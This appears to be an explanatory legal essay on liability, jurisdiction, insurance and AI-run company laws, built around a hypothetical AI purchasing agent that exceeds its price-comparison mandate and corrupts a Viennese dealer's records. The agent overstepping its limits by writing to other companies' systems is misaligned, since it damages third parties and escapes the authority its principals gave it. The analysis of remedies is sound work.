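As a condition of listing, a register could require operators to accept claims in the courts of the country where their agents cause harm, which would give those courts jurisdiction that a credential does not. It could also require operators to name someone there who can receive court papers. These rules would help the dealer more than any improvement in signatures.

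### Which country's law applies

An Austrian court would use the EU's Rome II Regulation, which determines which country's law governs most tort claims. The general rule is that the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, regardless of where the cause or the indirect consequences were. The dealer's records were in Vienna, so Austrian law would apply even though the agent ran on a server in Oregon.

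The answer is less certain if the dealer keeps its records with a cloud provider in Dublin. The manufacturer might argue that the damage occurred in Ireland. The dealer could reply that it suffered the damage where it uses the records, or that the case has a manifestly closer connection with Austria, which is a ground for departing from the general rule under Rome II. The dealer has the better argument, because the location of a cloud server is often arbitrary and unknown to both sides.

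Rome II doesn't bind courts outside the EU. A Californian court would compare how much applying each country's law would undermine the other's policies. A Brazilian court would probably apply the law of the place where the harm happened, but might disagree with other courts about where that was. The dealer's choice of court may therefore also determine which law applies.

### Proving fault in Austria

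In April, Otsuka and colleagues reported that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. They add that the EU's AI Act classifies risks but does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. Ordinary tort law still applies, but it wasn't written for AI agents.

The dealer generally has to prove that a defendant was careless and that this caused the loss. This is easiest to prove against the operator. Comparing prices only requires reading data, so a careful operator might have prevented the agent from sending update commands to strangers' systems. The case would be much stronger if the operator's records showed that the agent had damaged two other shops' data in October and that the operator had kept it running.

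The manufacturer is harder to hold liable, because hiring a specialist and asking for a price comparison isn't careless. Under Austrian law, a business is liable to strangers for a helper's mistakes mainly if the helper was unfit for the work or the business knew the helper was dangerous. Whether a court would extend this rule from employees to software is unsettled.

An instance identifier would let the dealer match its log to the operator's and show which version of the agent was running. That would help prove what happened, but not that anyone was careless. The mandate is more useful to the manufacturer, which can use it to show that it authorised orders and payments, not changes to another company's database. But a mandate sets limits between the manufacturer and its agent, so it can't remove a third party's claim.

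Austrian law rarely compensates purely financial loss when the parties have no contract, so the dealer should argue that the agent damaged its property and that the lost sales followed from that damage. The €30,000 for repairs is the safer part of the claim. A defendant who was only slightly negligent also generally doesn't owe lost profit, although a separate rule lets businesses recover it from each other.

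### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes claims over faulty software easier, but not for this dealer. It covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Products include software and AI systems, whether they run on the customer's computer or in the cloud, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

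Under the directive, victims have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually claim from an importer or an authorised representative inside it, which avoids much of the trouble with foreign courts.

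But only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and the dealer is a company. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but not of data used for professional purposes.

Even a sole trader would fail on the second point, because the directive excludes data with any professional use. Other property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work, so a van used for both deliveries and family holidays is covered. If the agent had wiped a Viennese family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. EU legislators excluded professional data because they feared too many lawsuits.

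Excluding business data from strict liability is defensible, since businesses can insure their data and keep backups. But agents that buy, sell and negotiate will often damage business records, and the directive leaves those losses to national law.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for victims who have to prove fault. It would have covered companies as well as individuals, so the dealer could have used it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

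The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company failed to comply, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. The dealer probably couldn't have used this rule, because a purchasing agent isn't normally high-risk under the AI Act.

The other main rule concerned causation. Even after proving that the operator carelessly skipped a safety test, the dealer would normally have to show that this led the agent to send the wrong commands, which is difficult with a model whose behaviour even its developer can't fully explain. The rule would have let the court presume this link if it was reasonably likely, and the operator could then have tried to disprove it. For systems that weren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

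Even under the withdrawn proposal, the dealer would have needed to prove carelessness, find a court and enforce the judgment. The proposal would have given the dealer some help with one step, so critics who call it the missing remedy for AI harm overstate what it contained.

### Negligence and product claims in the United States

In California, the dealer could claim that the operator was negligent, that the agent was a defective product, or both. A negligence claim is about the operator's conduct, such as giving the agent permission to write to other companies' systems. A product claim is about the agent's design, and the dealer could win it even if the operator had been careful.

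A product claim requires a product, and American courts, which developed these rules for physical goods, disagree about whether software counts. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death. That ruling concerned an app's design and a personal injury, and it doesn't bind California courts. An agent that a company runs as a service for a single customer looks less like a product than does an app that millions of people download.

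Both claims face the same obstacle as in Austria, because California generally doesn't let strangers recover purely financial loss. In 2019, its Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove their customers away. The Vienna dealer is in a better position because the agent changed the dealer's own records. Its success would depend on whether the court treated those records as property.

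The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law in the Perplexity case, expressly covers damage to data and allows civil claims, but not for negligent software design. The dealer would have to prove intentional access without authorisation, which is hard when its interface was open to everyone.

The main reason to sue in California is pre-trial discovery, which would let the dealer demand the operator's test results and incident reports. The main drawback is that each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. If the dealer has a 50% chance of winning €90,000 and would spend €60,000 on lawyers, it would lose €15,000 on average by suing.

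### How the companies can blame each other

At least three companies contributed to the accident, and each has a plausible reason to blame another:

| Company | Its likely argument | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model is a general tool, and the operator gave it the power to change records | Test results showing that the model often confuses reading with writing |
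| Operator | The model misread the interface, and the manufacturer asked for every dealer's stock levels | Earlier incidents, and the agent's permissions on that day |
| Manufacturer | It asked for prices and had no control over the software | The instruction, and any warnings it received |

All three can also blame the dealer for leaving its interface open. If an Austrian court held the dealer 25% responsible, the award would fall from €90,000 to €67,500.

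Since January 2026, a California law has prevented companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused harm autonomously. They can still argue that another company was at fault. Signed records of an agent's versions, permissions and hand-overs make these arguments easier to check, but a court still has to decide how careful each company should have been.

If several companies are at fault, the dealer may not have to work out each one's share. California generally lets a victim collect all of an economic loss from any one of them, and Austria does the same when their shares can't be separated. The company that pays then has to recover the others' shares from them.

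Once a company has compensated the dealer, terms of service affect how much it can recover from the others. Suppose the developer's terms limit its liability to the operator to €10,000 and require the operator to cover outsiders' claims. If the developer pays the dealer €90,000, it can demand all of it from the operator. If the operator pays, it can recover only €10,000 from the developer. The operator may have similar terms with the manufacturer. Such terms therefore tend to shift losses towards the customer, whichever company caused them, unless a court finds the terms unfair.

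These terms don't bind the dealer, which never accepted them. They can still delay its compensation, because a company has little reason to settle if it expects someone else to pay.

### Enforcing the judgment abroad

If the dealer wins in Austria, it can collect from the defendant's assets anywhere in the EU, even if the court had jurisdiction only because of an unpaid bill in Linz. For example, if the Munich seller still owed the Californian company for its advertising video, the dealer could try to have that money paid to itself.

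Most of the companies' assets are probably in California and São Paulo. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention requires its members to enforce many of each other's civil judgments. It binds the EU countries except Denmark, along with the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay and a few others. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it, and Brazil does not appear to have joined.

The convention would be little help even if both countries joined. For tort claims, it covers judgments about death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. Corrupted data isn't tangible property, and the agent ran in the United States. The dealer would need another ground, for example, that the defendant argued the case in Austria without objecting to the court's jurisdiction.

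The dealer therefore depends on local law. California has a statute for enforcing foreign money judgments, but its courts will not enforce a judgment if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant by American standards. An unrelated unpaid bill would be a weak basis for jurisdiction. In Brazil, the Superior Court of Justice has to approve a foreign judgment before it can be enforced. The court does not retry the case, but it checks matters such as whether the defendant received proper notice.

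A company identifier can keep the dealer from suing a different company with a similar name, but no credential makes a judgment enforceable. If the operator has no assets in the EU, suing it in California is probably better, despite the cost, because a Californian judgment needs no further approval there. To recover €90,000, the dealer may do best to claim on its own cyber insurance and leave the insurer to pursue the operator.

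### Making the operator of record pay

One proposal would make the operator of record liable without proof of fault. Austria already has a similar rule for cars, under which the keeper generally has to pay for an accident, within limits, even if they weren't careless. In 2020, the European Parliament recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some economic loss. The Commission did not adopt that approach in its 2022 proposal.

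This would help the dealer considerably, since it would only have to show that the operator's agent corrupted the records. The operator could then pursue the developer, whose contract and technical documents it already has. The operator is also best placed to prevent a repeat, because it can stop the agent.

Developers would have less reason to fix faults, though, if their terms let them pass nearly all the cost to operators. Legislators could prevent this by limiting such terms. Strict liability might also drive small operators out of business over mistakes they couldn't have foreseen, and some would respond by naming a shell company in the register. This last problem is the most serious for a foreign victim, because knowing whom to sue helps little if that company can't pay.

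### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance would provide money to pay claims against the party named in an agent's credential. If 10,000 agents are in use and one in 2,000 causes a €90,000 loss each year, the five claims would total €450,000, or €45 per agent before the insurer's costs.

This calculation assumes that accidents are independent, as car accidents mostly are, but agents that share a model can all fail in the same way. If a faulty update led 500 of them to each corrupt somebody's records in the same week, the claims would reach €45 million, a hundred times the expected annual cost. Insurers also have few past claims to estimate the risk from. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. A compulsory scheme would probably need a limit on each claim and a public or shared fund for extreme losses.

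A bond is simpler. The operator deposits, say, €100,000 with the register, which pays victims from it. The deposit is available even if the operator goes bankrupt, but it doesn't grow with the damage. If the agent had caused the same loss to three dealers, each would get about €33,000. A bond also ties up money that a small operator could otherwise use, so it suits a few large operators better than thousands of small ones.

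Either remedy works across borders only if the dealer can claim at home. Under the Green Card system for cars, each participating country has a bureau that handles claims for accidents caused by visiting foreign vehicles and recovers what it pays from the foreign insurer. A similar bureau in Vienna could pay the dealer and seek repayment from the Californian insurer, so the dealer could avoid most of the problems with foreign courts.

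An agent's credential could include the insurer's name, the policy limit and the expiry date, and the issuer could revoke it if the policy lapsed. But someone harmed by an agent may never have asked for its credential, so the insurance details should also be in a public register that anyone can search using the signature on a logged request. People harmed by agents that don't sign their requests would need a separate compensation fund, like those that many countries have for hit-and-run victims.

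Insurance with a claims bureau seems the most practical remedy for a loss of this size, but governments would have to agree on it, and they have not yet agreed on how to identify an agent.

### Companies run by agents

A more radical proposal is to put the agent in a company of its own. Hadfield and colleagues describe an "A-corp", which people would create and own but only agents would run. It could make contracts, own property, pay taxes and be sued. Businesses might be more willing to deal with an agent if they could sue its company for breaking a contract.

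Hadfield and colleagues also doubt that this is necessary, because tort law and ordinary companies already provide ways to hold people responsible for agents. They warn that owners could use an agent's company to avoid liability. Suppose the São Paulo manufacturer moved its purchasing agent into a subsidiary with €5,000 in the bank. The dealer's €90,000 claim would then be against the subsidiary, and unless a court held the manufacturer itself liable, the dealer would lose €85,000.

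Argentina's president, Javier Milei, draws the opposite conclusion in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), an official reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He argues that if AI-run companies are riskier, it is more important that victims can identify assets to claim against. He also expects such companies to be cautious, because bankruptcy would be equivalent to death for an AI.

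Harari objects that removing an accountable person creates the liability gap that company law is meant to prevent, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Critics add that the threat of prosecution restrains human executives but has little effect on an algorithm.

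Milei's argument is persuasive for an agent that has no owner, since some assets are better than none. It is much weaker for the purchasing agent, because the manufacturer and the operator already have assets, and a separate company would keep victims from claiming most of them. The claim that an AI would fear bankruptcy is speculation about future systems, and victims shouldn't have to rely on it.

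### Argentina's bill

Milei's government sent the bill to Congress on 29 May 2026, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. It would replace Argentina's 1972 companies law. The May text, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines a company of any type as "automated" if AI agents or autonomous algorithms carry out its business and its ordinary operation needs no staff. Such a company must include *Automatizada* in its name, which at least warns people who deal with it.

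An automated company would be liable, with its own assets, for harm its agents cause. The article that creates this liability sets no minimum for those assets and requires no insurance. Marval notes that the bill also prohibits public registries from adding conditions, so a registry couldn't impose either requirement. The owners would generally lose only what they had agreed to invest. Courts could disregard the company's separate legal status if somebody used it to break the law or frustrate the rights of others. They wouldn't need proof of fraudulent intent, but the bill requires them to use this power sparingly.

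The registration rules would help the Vienna dealer identify the company and notify it. Anyone could read a company's file for free, and a company without a physical office would need a registered electronic address where legal notices are binding. But the file would contain no financial information, so the dealer could not learn from it whether the company had any money.

The bill would also create a type of company for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run largely on rules written in software. Each company would need at least one human legal representative. The Next Web reports that whoever promotes a DAO would have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, and that a person would have to oversee compliance wherever money-laundering rules apply.

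Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told the Senate in June that there was no reason to expect automated companies to be less safe, as Ybarra (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. The government changed course on 19 August, when its Senate leader, Patricia Bullrich, announced that these companies would need a responsible person or company, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). Bullrich wanted their management to include at least one legal entity competent to control automated systems.

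The bill was then in a Senate committee without final wording, and no vote was expected before the second week of September. A separate bill from the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title.

Bullrich's change would give the dealer someone else to pursue, but how much that helps depends on the wording. If the responsible entity has to pay what the automated company can't, the dealer has a second source of money. If it only has to supervise, the dealer may have to prove that it supervised badly. The responsible entity could itself be a company with no assets.

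### Delaware's proposal

Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, is considering a more cautious experiment. According to Delaware News, a resolution asked the state's AI Commission to draft legislation by January 2026. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that a committee proposed a bill in June that would create the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), which an agent would run inside a supervised testing programme.

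The June draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), limits the programme to 30 months. An existing Delaware company would apply to test an idea and become the AIC's only member. The company would have to prove that it and the AIC had enough capital, and that it could shut the agent down. It would also have to report accidents promptly and let state officials inspect its records. The programme could exempt the company from some regulations, but not from civil damages, criminal law or consumer protection.

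The Innovation Attorney explains in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* that the member would keep its protection from the AIC's debts only under certain conditions. A contract would bind the AIC only if the agent's compliance system could prove the agent had acted within its authority. This would protect the AIC from an order like the €180,000 one, but a foreign seller would bear the loss if the AIC's own system failed to prove this authority.

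The draft gives less protection to strangers than to customers. Before approving a test, officials have to consider whether businesses that deal with the AIC would be safe if it failed. For everyone else, the applicant only has to describe the risks. The member would also accept Delaware's Court of Chancery as the only court for disputes over the AIC's transactions. The Vienna dealer made no transaction and never agreed to use that court, so it could argue that the restriction doesn't apply to its claim.

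Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) presented the plan to a wider audience in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would chair the committee that approves applicants. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which helped draft the bill. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Nay has a conflict of interest because his firm is building the technology. The conflict doesn't make the safeguards useless, but an independent body should decide whether a compliance system is good enough.

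The June draft has no sponsor or bill number. Delaware's regular legislative session ended on 30 June, so legislators would probably have to introduce a bill in the new assembly in January 2027.

Delaware's version is clearly better for a foreign victim than Argentina's May text because it requires capital, a known company behind the agent and a way to stop the agent. But an ordinary company with compulsory insurance could offer all of this without a new kind of legal entity.

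### Whether other countries must recognise such a company

No worldwide treaty requires Austria to recognise a company because Argentina or Delaware does. A 1956 Hague convention on recognising foreign companies never took effect. EU countries have to recognise companies from other EU countries, but not those from outside the EU. Some older treaties between pairs of countries also require recognition. One from 1954, for example, requires Germany to recognise American companies, although its negotiators almost certainly didn't foresee companies without managers.

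Where no treaty applies, Austrian courts generally use the law of the country where a company is actually managed. That country is hard to identify when the company's only manager is software on rented servers. HCCH reports the same problem with DAOs and lists several possible substitutes, including the location of the core developers, a choice of law written into the code, and the country most closely connected with the organisation's activities. The last of these is the safest for victims because a company's founders could control the other two.

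Recognition also affects the owner's liability. Rome II doesn't cover a member's personal liability for a company's debts, so an Austrian court could apply Austrian law to the claim over the damaged records but Delaware law when deciding whether the AIC's member has to pay.

If a court refuses to recognize the company, the owner may lose protection from personal liability. In 2008, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company managed from Germany as a partnership, whose members can be personally liable. If an Austrian court took the same approach to an automated company, the dealer would have a claim against the people or companies behind it. If nobody owned the company, refusing recognition would leave the dealer with no one to sue.
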